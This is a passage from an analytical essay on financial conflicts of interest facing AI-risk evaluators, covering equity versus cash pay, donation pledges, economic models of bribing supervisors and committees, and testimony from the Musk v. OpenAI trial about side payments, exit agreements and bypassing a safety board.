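The experiments in the previous section support the third premise, though their participants had far less at stake than people who hold shares in AI developers. Some of these shareholders think the premise doesn't apply to them, and others knowingly accept the risk.

At the end of October 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, to help Anthropic design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he wrote that he would try to arrange his life so that he could comfortably quit or see his Anthropic shares lose value, but that some risk of distorted incentives remained. Scholl asked him why he was taking any equity.

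Carlsmith agreed that equity can bias a safety judgment. He added that it can do harm even without self-deception, because what is best for a shareholder may not be best for the world. He took the equity anyway, partly because of how much he could donate and partly for more personal reasons, such as security, the freedom to fund his own projects, and being able to help his family and perhaps raise children. He said he would keep thinking about it and might give up the equity if his role or the wider situation changed.

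This answer is candid and understandable. But the person with the conflict also decides when it has become too serious, and deciding that it has can quickly become more expensive. Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion at the time of the 2025 buyback to $1.5 trillion at its listing.

An Anthropic employee who commented on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* went further and thought equity had almost no effect on their decisions. They reported never noticing it when they argued internally for things that would cost the company money. They had found it easy to pledge half of their equity to charity, and thought someone really motivated by equity would have put more effort into reducing taxes. They thought their friends, their colleagues and having a secure, high-status job biased them much more, and that even the choice to live in Berkeley or San Francisco probably mattered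 ten times as much as equity.

Another commenter replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. This answers the first argument well but the others less well, because they concern what the employee did rather than what they noticed. In the company-valuation study, even agents paid a flat fee leaned towards their client, which gives the point about colleagues some experimental support. If the employee is right, paying in cash instead of shares would remove only a small part of the bias, but there is no obvious reason why a company couldn't address both shares and the influence of colleagues.

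Holding equity does not stop all staff from speaking out about risk. In September 2026, as the listing approached, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger wrote publicly that there was a more than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. Jacob Coxon resigned from the company over similar fears.

But these warnings were about AI in general and didn't block a particular model. The listing also went ahead two months later, so by the formula above, the warnings may have cost the people who gave them very little. A harder test would be a finding that a particular profitable model must not go on sale, made by someone whose judgment the company would follow. Outsiders rarely see such findings, and never see those that evaluators talked themselves out of making.

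It is also unclear whether people respond to sums like $240,000 when their wealth changes by more than that in a day. By the Tuesday after the listing, Anthropic's shares had fallen from their opening price of $111.50 to below the listing price, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. A stake worth $8 million at the listing price would have been worth $10.7 million at the opening and lost that entire gain within a week. Some people would then stop following the price, while others would check it every hour.

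### Can developers afford to pay cash?

One commenter on Scholl's post estimated that replacing equity with cash for a thousand researchers would cost about $600 million a year. Others replied that only a small fraction of those researchers work on risk evaluation, and that OpenAI could probably raise the money even for all of them.

The objection is weaker now. If Anthropic had 100 risk evaluators and paid each of them $2 million a year in cash instead of equity, it would spend $200 million a year. By comparison, thezvi puts the company's funds at $131 billion and its cash flow for the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion. Anthropic has enormous computing bills, but spending $200 million would make little difference to its ability to pay them.

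A more serious problem is that cash doesn't grow with a successful company as equity does. If the hypothetical evaluator in the first section had taken $883,000 in cash instead of equity, a fair price at the time, they would have had $4.6 million less by the time the company listed. The company could make up the difference by raising cash pay whenever the share price rises, but that would give the evaluator a stake in the share price again. A cash package that doesn't depend on the share price will therefore look like a bad deal at any company that does well, and candidates know this when they choose a job.

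Carlsmith distinguishes four ideas that are easy to confuse: giving no employees equity, giving safety staff the same value in cash, paying safety staff less, and expecting them to give up their equity voluntarily. He worries that paying safety staff less would push people out of safety work and towards building more capable models, especially people who care somewhat about safety but also about money. He thinks many strong researchers fit that description.

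Scholl proposes changing the form of the pay without cutting it, which avoids this problem at least at the time of hiring. An informal expectation that decent people will refuse their shares would be much worse, because only the most conscientious staff would follow it, and they would lose millions of dollars.

Three other problems would remain even if the pay were right. Changing future pay doesn't affect the shares evaluators already own, and many Anthropic employees can't sell most of theirs until spring 2027. Evaluators could also use their cash to buy shares in other AI companies, as Carlsmith already had. Scholl would ideally like people with influence over risk assessment to sell those too, but considers them a smaller problem because staff have much more influence over their own employer's value. Finally, a company can't usefully switch its founders to cash when each already owns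 about $20 billion of stock, and the founders have the most say over releases.

One commenter would have preferred that no technical or policy staff hold equity, so that more people could look at the problem without a financial stake distorting their judgment. But this would cost far more than a rule covering only evaluators, and the staff who build the models would lose a large part of the reward for their success. Under the narrower rule, the company has to decide who counts as an evaluator, and people would find it harder to move in and out of the role.

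### Is a costly warning more credible?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had raised a similar proposal with various people before Scholl's post, and he reported the strongest objection he knew. If evaluators hold as much equity as everyone else, they lose money when they give a warning that could ruin the company, so colleagues can see that they mean it. Paying evaluators like other employees also keeps them part of the group, so colleagues may feel some loyalty to them and respect a very costly decision, instead of treating them as members of a rival "AI safety" tribe.

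The objection deserves more than a quick dismissal, because a warning achieves nothing if the company ignores it. Suppose evaluators examine 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous. Those who receive only cash catch 80% of the dangerous models but also raise a false alarm about 10% of the safe ones. Those with equity are more reluctant to give warnings, so they catch only 50% but raise a false alarm about just 2%. (These rates are made up to show how the argument works.)

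| | Paid in cash | Paid in equity |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models with a warning | 80 | 50 |
| Safe models with a warning | 90 | 18 |
| Share of warnings that are correct | 47% | 74% |
| Dangerous models passed as safe | 20 | 50 |

Evaluators who hold equity are more credible when they warn of a risk, but less credible when they say a model is safe. Executives hear far more reassurances than warnings, and the public relies on those reassurances every time a model comes out.

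Whether paying evaluators in equity or cash stops more dangerous models depends on how often the company acts on their warnings. If it acts on 80% of the warnings from evaluators with equity, it stops 40 dangerous models. With cash-paid evaluators, it would stop more than 40 if it acted on over half of their warnings. Greenblatt also saw the key question as how much of the problem comes from evaluators failing to give warnings and how much comes from their warnings being ignored.

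Scholl replied that the objection gets things backwards, because ideally an evaluator estimates the risk objectively and the company then takes actions that it has preferably fixed in advance. If the result depends on how loyal the evaluator seems, or on how much money the warning cost them, Scholl argued, the company's system for managing risk is broken. Greenblatt agreed, but he doesn't expect those systems to work in practice, and he thinks fixing the right actions in advance is tricky even in good conditions.

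He still favours paying evaluators in cash. If he were confident that all of them were incorruptible altruists, he would find the case for normal equity pretty good, but that is not how he understands the situation at AI companies. This seems right, and Scholl's ideal strengthens the case for cash, because the more a company binds itself to act on its evaluators' findings, the less it needs a costly signal and the more money evaluators who hold shares can lose by reporting a finding.

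The value of the signal also depends on the audience. As another commenter noted, "we're in the same boat" may persuade colleagues who hold the same shares. Outsiders often can't tell what is in a company's interest, and many think talk of extinction is a form of advertising. They find an evaluator with no shares easier to believe.

### Giving the shares away

Giving equity to charity might reduce the problem without changing anyone's pay, and many people at Anthropic plan to give away much of theirs. The seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, a share worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the prospectus describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, and leaves the timing and recipients open. Other employees' pledges can be firmer. For example,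 the employee who considered equity a minor influence had made a legally binding pledge to give away half.

Anthropic matches employees' donations of equity with its own shares. It gives three shares for every one that longer-serving staff donate, on up to half of their equity, and one for one on up to a quarter for newer staff. Suppose the evaluator with $8 million joined early and pledges half. The evaluator keeps $4 million, and charities of the evaluator's choice will receive $4 million from the pledge and $12 million from the company. The same warning now has an expected cost of $120,000 to the evaluator and $480,000 to the charities. The pledge therefore halves the evaluator's selfish interest in the share price but raises the total the evaluator may care about from $8 million to $20 million.

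Most people care more about their own money than about a charity's, so a pledge to give the money away probably weakens the conflict of interest for them. It may weaken it less for someone who is very committed to the causes. An extra billion dollars would hardly improve the life of a founder who already has $20 billion, but it could pay for a great deal of medical research or poverty relief. A generous billionaire may have more reason to worry about a 10% fall in the share price than a selfish one. Few people would tell themselves that a risky release is acceptable because it makes them richer, but more might if they thought the money would save lives.

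Charitable motives may have led some staff to hold more equity. An Anthropic employee who helps colleagues plan their donations believed that many of them had used money from earlier share sales to exercise more stock options, because this could greatly increase how much they could give later. That may be excellent planning for a donor, but it also makes these employees more dependent on the share price.

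The employee with the binding pledge responded to this worry by pointing out that their colleagues hold far more equity and want to support similar causes. Even without any shares, the employee would therefore have about 99% of the same altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed. This is a fair defence of that one person's equity, but it also means that paying an evaluator in cash would leave the altruistic interest almost unchanged, as long as the evaluator's friends and favourite charities expect to benefit.

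The company's charitable fund strengthens that interest. The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund has 5% of the company, and the board can give it another 2% for each 50% rise in the company's value, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). The fund's nearly 850 million shares were worth about $70 billion at the listing price. A 50% rise in the share price, to $124.50, would more than double the fund's value to about $148 billion if the board added the extra shares.

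If a charity sells donated shares at once and invests the money in something unrelated, neither the donor nor the charity has a reason to care about the share price afterwards. If the charity keeps the shares, the gift only changes who profits. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a couple who invested early in Anthropic, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, but the nonprofit still benefits from a higher price for as long as it keeps the shares. Someone who promises to donate shares later still owns them in the meantime.

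A founder can also give shares away without losing power. Each founder keeps a say over the founders' joint 50.1% vote as long as they hold at least 2% of the shares they had at the listing. A founder could therefore donate 98%, keep about $400 million, and have as much say as before. This would be a fairly good way to limit conflicts of interest, since the warning in the example would cost that founder $12 million instead of $600 million. But the founder would have to give the shares away soon, and the charities would have to sell them.

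Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that two contracts filed with the prospectus permanently give Dario Amodei the votes of shares that belong to charities. He doesn't profit from those shares, so voting them creates less of a financial conflict than voting his own. But the charities can't vote them against him, even if they come to think the company is being reckless.

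The practical effect is small. Financial Express lists about 245 million of the roughly 17 billion shares under Amodei's name, including the charities' shares, and the founders' joint vote outweighs all the ordinary shares anyway. Still, these charities are not independent shareholders who might restrain the chief executive.

### Shares that pay only if AI goes well

A commenter on Scholl's post suggested "windfall equity", which would pay out only if the company or anyone else produced AI that safely and massively improved the world. The idea is attractive because it is meant to reward evaluators for the outcome they are supposed to protect. Unlike ordinary shares, windfall equity would not pay out if a model made the company rich but did serious harm.

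Windfall equity improves on ordinary shares less than it seems to in the worst cases. Suppose a release has a 90% chance of going very well, an 8% chance of enriching the company while harming the world, and a 2% chance of killing everyone. Ordinary shares pay off in the first two cases and windfall equity only in the first. Neither benefits the evaluator in the third, because the evaluator would be dead. The two therefore create different incentives only in the second case. That case matters a lot, but many safety researchers worry more about the third.

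The evaluator's incentives depend on whether the condition for the reward refers to "the company" or "the world". If the evaluator's own employer has to build the beneficial AI, stopping a release still puts the reward at risk, and the evaluator still wants the employer to win the race. If the reward also pays when a competitor succeeds, stopping a dangerous release puts the reward at much less risk and may even make it more likely. The reward would then have to be paid in something other than the developer's shares, which might be worth little if a competitor won.

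Somebody would also have to decide whether AI had massively improved the world, perhaps decades later and with billions of dollars depending on the answer, and company insiders would have a conflict of interest. One evaluator's findings also have so little effect on the world's future that the reward might not change how carefully they read test results.

Another commenter proposed paying evaluators nothing until they were conclusively proven right, and then giving them a huge prize. Someone objected that only people with other income could afford to do the job, and that those who ran short of money would be easy to influence. A prize for warnings would also encourage evaluators to exaggerate. Even an honest evaluator would have trouble collecting it, because if the company heeds a warning and cancels the release, the disaster that would have proved the evaluator right never happens.

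## Private rewards to a few key people

Equity gives almost everyone at an AI developer some reason to favour a release, but it would be an expensive way to influence one safety decision because most of the people who receive it have no say in that decision. A few people write the risk assessment and a few more approve it. Someone who wants a particular answer needs to win over only these people, and economists have worked out how little that may cost.

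### Paying the inspector

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a 1985 working paper published as a journal article in 1986, the economist Jean Tirole described an organisation with three levels. An agent does the work, a supervisor sees how well the agent does it, and a principal has to rely on the supervisor's report. One of his examples is a worker, a foreman and a manager, and another is a doctoral student, an adviser and the economics profession. At an AI developer, the agent could be the head of a product team, the supervisor a risk evaluator, and the principal the board.

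If the board can see every payment, the problem has an easy solution in theory. It pays the evaluator a fixed salary, so the evaluator gains nothing by lying, and the board learns as much as if it had run the tests itself. (The experiments on flat fees suggest that real evaluators would still lean towards their colleagues.)

The solution fails once the agent can secretly reward the supervisor. Suppose a bad report would cost the product head a $3 million bonus. An evaluator on a fixed salary loses nothing by keeping quiet, so a favour worth less than $3 million can leave both better off. In one of Tirole's examples, a supervisor checks a sample of a worker's output and can always understate the number of faults. The reports then become worthless, so the principal gains nothing by hiring a supervisor.

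To prevent the deal, the board has to make honesty worth at least as much to the evaluator as the best favour the product head could offer:

reward for reporting bad news ≥ agent's loss from the news × share of the favour's cost that reaches the supervisor

The last term matters because, as Tirole noted, hidden rewards are mostly not cash. If a favour that costs the product head a dollar is worth only 40 cents to the evaluator, the board has to offer $1.2 million instead of $3 million. Either sum would tempt the evaluator to report dangers that don't exist, unless somebody can check the evidence. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) points to a further difficulty in Tirole's model. A supervisor who dislikes risk prefers a steady income, but a supervisor with a steady income can be bribed cheaply to stay silent.

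Reducing what the agent stands to lose is usually better. If the product head's bonus were $300,000, a reward of $120,000 would be enough. Tirole concluded that organisations can't use very strong incentives where people can collude, and that they tend to fall back on impersonal rules. A fixed danger threshold is one such rule, and it gives an evaluator less room to change a judgement in return for a reward.

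Some evidence suggests that supervisors cover for the people they supervise. Tirole cites a 1963 book by the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a Paris accounting agency and the French state tobacco monopoly. Crozier found that managers struggled to get information from foremen, who mostly sided with the workers. An evaluator who has lunch every day with the people who built the model may be in a similar position.

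The agent can also reward the supervisor for not looking. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) describes a supervisor who accepts a payment in advance and stops monitoring. An evaluator who skips a demanding test has no bad news to hide, and can truthfully tell the board that the tests found nothing. Bac and Kucuksenel showed that the principal can ignore this danger if supervision is cheap and likely to produce information. Testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities is expensive and often inconclusive, so AI developers may not meet that condition.

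In Tirole's model, the person who fears bad news and the person who sets the supervisor's pay are different people. This makes the model too optimistic for AI developers, where a chief executive who wants a release usually has a lot of influence over the evaluator's salary and career, and so doesn't need to arrange a secret payment.

### Why a committee can be cheaper than one person

The economist Ernesto Dal Bó showed in *Bribing Voters* (2004; journal version 2007) that winning over several committee members can cost far less than winning over a single decision-maker. Giving a decision to a committee may therefore be a weaker safeguard than it appears.

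Suppose a five-member safety committee votes on whether to release a model, and three votes are enough. All five members think the release would be a mistake, and each would give up $1 million to prevent it. The chief executive, who can see how everyone votes, privately makes each of them the same offer. A yes vote earns $100. It earns another $1 million if it turns out to be decisive, which means that the release would have failed without it. Each member then faces these outcomes:

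| Other members voting yes | Result of voting no | Result of voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| None or one (the release fails either way) | $0 | $100 |
| Two (this vote is decisive) | $0 | $100, after a $1 million loss and a $1 million payment |
| Three or four (the release passes either way) | –$1,000,000 | –$999,900 |

Voting yes leaves a member $100 better off whatever the others do, so all five vote yes. Because no single vote is decisive, the chief executive keeps every promise and pays $500 in total, while the members together suffer a loss they value at $5 million. A member who held the power alone would have refused anything less than $1 million.

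A member has a reason to resist only when their vote is decisive, and the large promise removes that reason. In every other case, the release passes or fails regardless of that member's vote, so even a trivial reward is enough. Dal Bó stresses that the scheme depends on being able to reward decisive votes differently from other votes.

The chief executive could also approach only four members, pay $400 and win by four votes to one. A dissenting vote therefore does not prove that a committee is independent. Talking to each other beforehand does not help the members either, because if all five promise to vote no, each still gains $100 by breaking the promise. A binding agreement to fine anyone who votes yes would work, but a safety committee seems unlikely to sign one.

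Few people would accept $100 to approve a release they thought was seriously dangerous. Members also have to trust the person making the offer. Suppose a member sees a 10% chance of casting the decisive vote and a 20% chance that the chief executive would then refuse to pay the $1 million. The expected loss from voting yes is $1 million × 0.10 × 0.20, or $20,000, so the small payment has to exceed that. Five such payments come to about $100,000, which is still a tenth of what it would take to persuade one person deciding alone.

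No one is known to have made such an offer to a safety committee at an AI developer, but a milder version would sound like ordinary office politics. An executive might tell each member separately, "I don't think it will come down to you, but if it does, I won't forget it."

The model fits some committees better than others. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, so its votes don't decide whether a release goes ahead. Its members could tell themselves that agreeing with the leadership made no difference, and nobody would need to promise them a large reward for a decisive vote. The board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release, so it is more like the committee in the example.

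### Rules that raise the price

Dal Bó went on to relax the assumptions one at a time. With the same five members, the chief executive would have to pay roughly these amounts:

| Conditions | Cost of getting the release approved |
|---|---|
| Open voting, and members care only about the outcome | $400 |
| Open voting, and a yes vote also costs each member $100,000 in conscience or reputation | $400,000 |
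| Secret ballot, and members care only about the outcome | $3 million |
| The release needs all five votes | $5 million |

With a secret ballot, the chief executive can't tell who voted yes and can only reward the result. The chief executive has to promise three members slightly more than $1 million each if the release goes ahead, and actually pay them when it does.

Under a unanimity rule, every vote is decisive, so the chief executive has to compensate all five members in full. But one stubborn or mistaken member can also block every release, and a competitor trying to stop a release would need to win over only one member.

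Dal Bó considers a compromise in which the committee first votes secretly on whether to switch to unanimity, then votes on the proposal. How much this protects against capture depends on how many members must agree to the switch. Capture costs the full $5 million if one member can demand the switch, and about $3 million if three must agree. If all five must agree, it costs only $1 million, because the chief executive can keep majority voting by winning over one member.

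Members who care about how they vote, as well as the outcome, are harder to win over. If a member would need $100,000 to offset the harm to their conscience or reputation from approving a dangerous model, the chief executive has to compensate them for that harm even when their vote isn't decisive. In Dal Bó's general formula, the outsider pays the whole committee, which would cost $500,000, but paying four members is enough here.

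Open voting puts members' reputations at stake, but it also lets the chief executive see whom to reward. If a secret ballot removed all the reputational harm of a yes vote, open voting would protect this committee better only if each member considered that harm worse than losing $750,000. Dal Bó recommends secrecy unless the people watching apply strong and well-informed pressure. Outsiders rarely know what a developer's tests found, and many of the insiders who do know own shares. That is a reason to keep individual votes from the executives, even if someone independent can see them.

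An executive who has kept promises for years is easier to believe, but colleagues who have worked together for years may also trust each other enough to resist. Secret voting protects a small committee less over time. *Buying votes with imperfect local knowledge and a secret ballot* models a political broker who never sees how anyone votes but makes future bribes depend on whether the candidate gets enough votes. Similarly, an executive could keep handing out favours as long as the committee keeps approving releases, without ever mentioning a vote.

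All these prices are trivial for a founder with $20 billion in shares. The voting rules protect a committee mainly when its members care so much about the outcome that nobody could afford to pay enough of them to change their votes. A member who believes that a release might kill everyone may refuse any amount, while one who owns a lot of equity and already half wants the release may accept very little.

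### Altman's gift to Brockman

The best-documented side payment at an AI developer became public in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026) reports that in 2017 Sam Altman gave Greg Brockman a percentage of his family office, the firm that manages his private wealth. The stake was worth $10 million at the time.

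Altman mentioned the arrangement with Brockman to Jared Birchall, the head of Musk's family office. Birchall then wrote to Musk that Altman had compensated Brockman "on the side", and that Brockman would probably have "a greater allegiance to Sam" as a result. Musk forwarded the email to Brockman with two question marks. Asked in court whether he was loyal to Altman, Brockman replied, "I don't know I would say it quite like that."

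In 2017, OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit, and its founders disagreed about whether to set up a for-profit arm and who should control it. Musk's lawyers argued that the gift had compromised Brockman's independence in that dispute. Brockman agreed in court that he owed fiduciary duties to the nonprofit, according to Local News Matters, so he had to put its interests ahead of his own. He therefore had a conflict of interest whenever he had to judge Altman's plans on the nonprofit's behalf.

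There is also a fairly innocent explanation. A nonprofit has no shares to give its staff, and OpenAI was competing with Google for researchers. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Altman said he donated $3.75 million to the nonprofit and then gave early employees "a multiple of that" in equity interests of his own. If Brockman's stake was part of this, Altman may have been topping up the pay of someone the nonprofit couldn't afford. He also told Musk's money manager about it, which suggests he wasn't trying to hide it from Musk. But the experiments on gifts suggest that a generous motive wouldn't stop the recipient from feeling obligated.

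Brockman's other holdings create more obvious conflicts. He owned shares in the chipmaker Cerebras while OpenAI was discussing whether to buy it, and The Indian Express reports that he argued for an acquisition or merger. OpenAI has since said it will spend heavily on Cerebras chips. Brockman testified that he had told colleagues about the shares but not Musk directly, because "Elon is sometimes hard to get a hold of". He also has a stake in Helion, a fusion company in which Altman is a major investor. Altman left Helion's board in March 2026 because Helion and OpenAI were looking to work together.

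All of this is small next to Brockman's stake of almost $30 billion in OpenAI itself, for which he paid nothing. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman grilled about his $30B personal stake* (2026) quotes him as saying that compensation was "certainly secondary to the mission". He added that when he received the stake in 2018, there was no sign that OpenAI would ever succeed financially. Musk's lawyers produced a journal entry from August 2017 in which Brockman had asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to 1B?" He explained that a billion dollars would make all the work worthwhile. When the lawyers asked whether he had given back the other $29 billion, he conceded that he had not.

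The family office stake could have influenced Brockman a good deal in 2017, when he had no OpenAI shares. Its original value is only about 0.03% of what his OpenAI stake is worth now, so unless it has grown enormously, it probably has little influence on him today. Even in 2017 he didn't simply follow Altman's interests. He and fellow co-founder Ilya Sutskever proposed a structure that would have given Musk a bare majority and each of themselves 11%. It is unclear whether they proposed this before or after the gift.

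OpenAI's defence focused on Musk. The company argued that he had agreed in 2017 that it needed a for-profit arm, had demanded full control and left when he didn't get it, and was now trying to help his own AI company. According to Techzine, it also stressed that a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, still governs the business. Brockman called the foundation the best-resourced nonprofit in history. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the founders looted a charity, but it doesn't address whether private payments between executives affect their judgment.

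The court never settled that question, because a nine-member advisory jury unanimously found on 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The Free Press Journal reports that the time limit was three years for the claim that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a charitable trust and two years for the claim that they had unjustly enriched themselves. Musk sued in 2024, and the jury found that any harm to him had occurred before the cut-off dates. His lawyers promised to appeal. The verdict does not establish whether Altman and Brockman did what Musk alleged.

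Altman gave Brockman the family office stake privately. It was valuable, and someone who heard about it at the time expected it to create loyalty. No reported testimony connects the stake to a particular safety decision, such as a release that Brockman would otherwise have opposed, and there is no evidence that Altman asked for anything in return. It is unknown whether the stake made Brockman more loyal, or whether any such loyalty made a model less safe.

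### Going round the safety board

The testimony most directly relevant to safety in the same trial did not involve a payment. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the company's deployment safety board, which reviews models before release. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, Murati answered "no". According to AI Directory, she checked with another executive, Jason Kwon, and made sure the model went through the board anyway.

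Tasha McCauley, a former director, similarly testified that Altman had told the company's directors that three variants of ChatGPT had been through the safety board when only one had, Courthouse News reports. Altman rejected claims that he was dishonest, according to Fortune. Murati now runs a competing AI company, which is a reason for some caution about her account, although she testified under oath.

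If Murati and McCauley are right, rules on pay would not have prevented either incident. Dal Bó's outsider needs at least a few hundred dollars to capture a committee, but an executive can keep a model away from the committee without paying anyone. To prevent this, a developer could require written legal clearance for any exemption and send it straight to the safety board, so that nobody has to rely on one executive's account of what the lawyers said, as Murati would have if she hadn't asked someone else.

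### Retention grants, promotions and computing power

Most selective rewards go through the ordinary pay system and look normal. A retention grant is extra pay or equity that a company gives to someone it fears losing, usually on condition that they stay for some years. Suppose a developer gives its head of evaluations a $4 million grant a month before a major release. If giving a warning would raise that person's chance of losing the job, and the whole grant with it, by five percentage points, the grant adds $200,000 to the expected cost of giving the warning. The grant may also make the evaluator grateful to the executive who approved it.

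But the evaluator may simply have had a better offer elsewhere. Competition for AI researchers has been intense. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta disputed his description. Companies have also fought over staff in court. Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of taking its trade secrets by hiring its employees, but a San Francisco judge dismissed the suit in June 2026. South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that, in the judge's view, xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer, Xuechen Li, to steal anything. xAI has appealed, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). These disputes weren't about risk evaluation, but they help explain why an employer might quickly make a generous offer to someone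 it doesn't want to lose.

Outside offers can make evaluators more independent, because someone who can easily find another job has less to fear from being dismissed. The effect is weaker if the only offers come from other AI developers, which may not want an evaluator with a reputation for blocking releases.

Promotions are even harder to interpret. A company should promote evaluators with good judgment, which rules out those who constantly raise false alarms. But executives who want a release may sincerely mistake agreement with them for good judgment, for the reasons the experiments on bias suggest. Over several years, staff can learn which findings help their careers, even if no one offers them a reward.

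Access and computing resources may influence safety researchers more than money does. A researcher who is already rich may care little about another million dollars but a great deal about studying an unreleased model, attending the meeting where executives decide whether to release it, or getting enough chips to run an important experiment. Such rewards could be particularly effective because the researcher can use them to make AI safer, so they don't feel like personal gain. Someone who would be ashamed to approve a release for a bonus might soften a report to protect their team's computing budget, and believe that this was better for safety in the long run.

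Companies also have good reasons to limit who gets chips and access to unreleased models. Chips are scarce, so most teams get fewer than they ask for. An unreleased model is a valuable secret, and a developer that shows it only to a small group may be worried about theft rather than criticism.

Looking for a pattern over time can help separate innocent rewards from improper ones. Suppose a developer has 20 evaluators, ten of whom have opposed at least one release. Over three years, two of those ten receive a retention grant, compared with seven of the other ten. Even if the grants had nothing to do with the evaluators' findings, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The seven may also have had more outside offers. To investigate, a board would need to know who had competing offers, who approved each grant and what decisions were pending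 at the time, so the company would have to record all of this when it made the grants.

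## Pay that depends on staying and keeping quiet

A retention grant influences its recipient mainly because the company can still withhold it. The same is true of much of the wealth at a private AI developer. An employee can hold equity worth millions on paper but still have to keep the job, leave on good terms and wait for the company to arrange a share sale before turning any of it into cash.

Take an invented evaluator who joined a private developer two years ago with $8 million of equity that vests over four years. Half of it has vested, and the evaluator has sold none. There are four ways to lose some of this money:

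| Event | What the evaluator could lose | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Resigning now | $4 million of unvested equity | The evaluator |
| Dismissal | The same $4 million | The company |
| Refusing to sign an exit agreement | Up to $4 million of vested equity, if the contract allows it | The evaluator, on the company's terms |
| Exclusion from a tender offer | The chance to sell the vested $4 million | The company |

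Employees who resign ordinarily lose their unvested equity. Dismissal gives the company more power because the company chooses the date. New staff are especially exposed, since they usually have to work for six or twelve months before any equity vests. OpenAI abolished that waiting period for new staff in December 2025, so a recruit it dismisses after five months now keeps five months' worth of equity.

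Particle.news' *OpenAI Employees Reaped $6.6 Billion in Pre-IPO Stock Sale* reports that more than 600 current and former staff took part in OpenAI's October 2025 tender offer, an average of roughly $11 million each. Only people who had held their shares for two years could sell. A company loses the power to exclude people from such sales once it goes public and the waiting period ends. Both OpenAI and Anthropic still have this power, though Anthropic will soon lose it.

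An employer may threaten staff with the loss of this pay, or it may have a contract term that allows the loss and never tell them about the term. Staff may also fear a loss that nobody has threatened and no contract mentions. This fear leaves no documents for a journalist to find, and it may remain after a company withdraws its threats and deletes the contract term.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

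OpenAI used both threats and contract terms. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the company had asked departing staff to sign exit agreements since at least 2017, and that its paperwork tied these agreements to equity from 2019. People who signed gave up any legal claims against the company and promised not to disparage it for the rest of their lives. They also promised to keep the agreement secret, and accepted liability for all the damage OpenAI suffered if they broke it. In return, they kept the vested equity they had already earned but received no new money.

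Vox, which revealed the agreements in May 2024, obtained hundreds of pages of documents showing how OpenAI got people to sign. OpenAI told departing staff in a letter that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested equity. In at least two cases the documents expired after only seven days. When one employee asked for two more weeks to review them, a representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity".

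Most people signed. One person refused and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent different paperwork, which no longer threatened to cancel the equity but said that anyone who didn't sign would be excluded from future tender offers. This was nearly as bad for someone whose shares had no other buyer. The change also allowed OpenAI to say truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

The contract terms went further than the threats. Under the incorporation documents of the company that managed the equity, OpenAI could reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero and decide who took part in tender offers. It could also buy back a former employee's equity at "fair market value". CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024) reported that staff had sent the tax authorities forms giving the fair market value of their grants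 as $0. Some wondered if OpenAI could use the same figure to take their shares for nothing. OpenAI told CNBC that it had never cancelled vested equity or required a repurchase at $0.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level ability. He refused to sign its exit agreement, which barred people who signed from even saying that it existed. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the vested equity he risked at nearly $2 million. *OpenAI changes exit contracts so employees can leave without having equity revoked* (Davies, 2024) reports that he was free to hint online at what leaving had cost him because he hadn't promised secrecy.

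OpenAI backed down within a week of the Vox report. Altman apologised the day after the report, writing that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". Vox then found that he had signed the incorporation documents in April 2023. He may have been telling the truth, since chief executives do sign documents they haven't read closely. If so, nobody senior had been paying attention to a clause worth millions of dollars to many of the staff.

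On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees in writing that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and released most former staff from theirs. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the exceptions were agreements in which the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. Kokotajlo would therefore keep his equity if the company kept its word.

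### What the reversal left in place

The May announcement did not settle who could sell shares. In at least two earlier tender offers, current employees could each sell up to $10 million of shares, while former employees could sell only $2 million and usually had to wait months longer. With roughly one offer a year, someone with $10 million in shares could sell them all in one offer by staying, but would need about five years after leaving. Former employees who had joined competitors were not included in the official tender offers.

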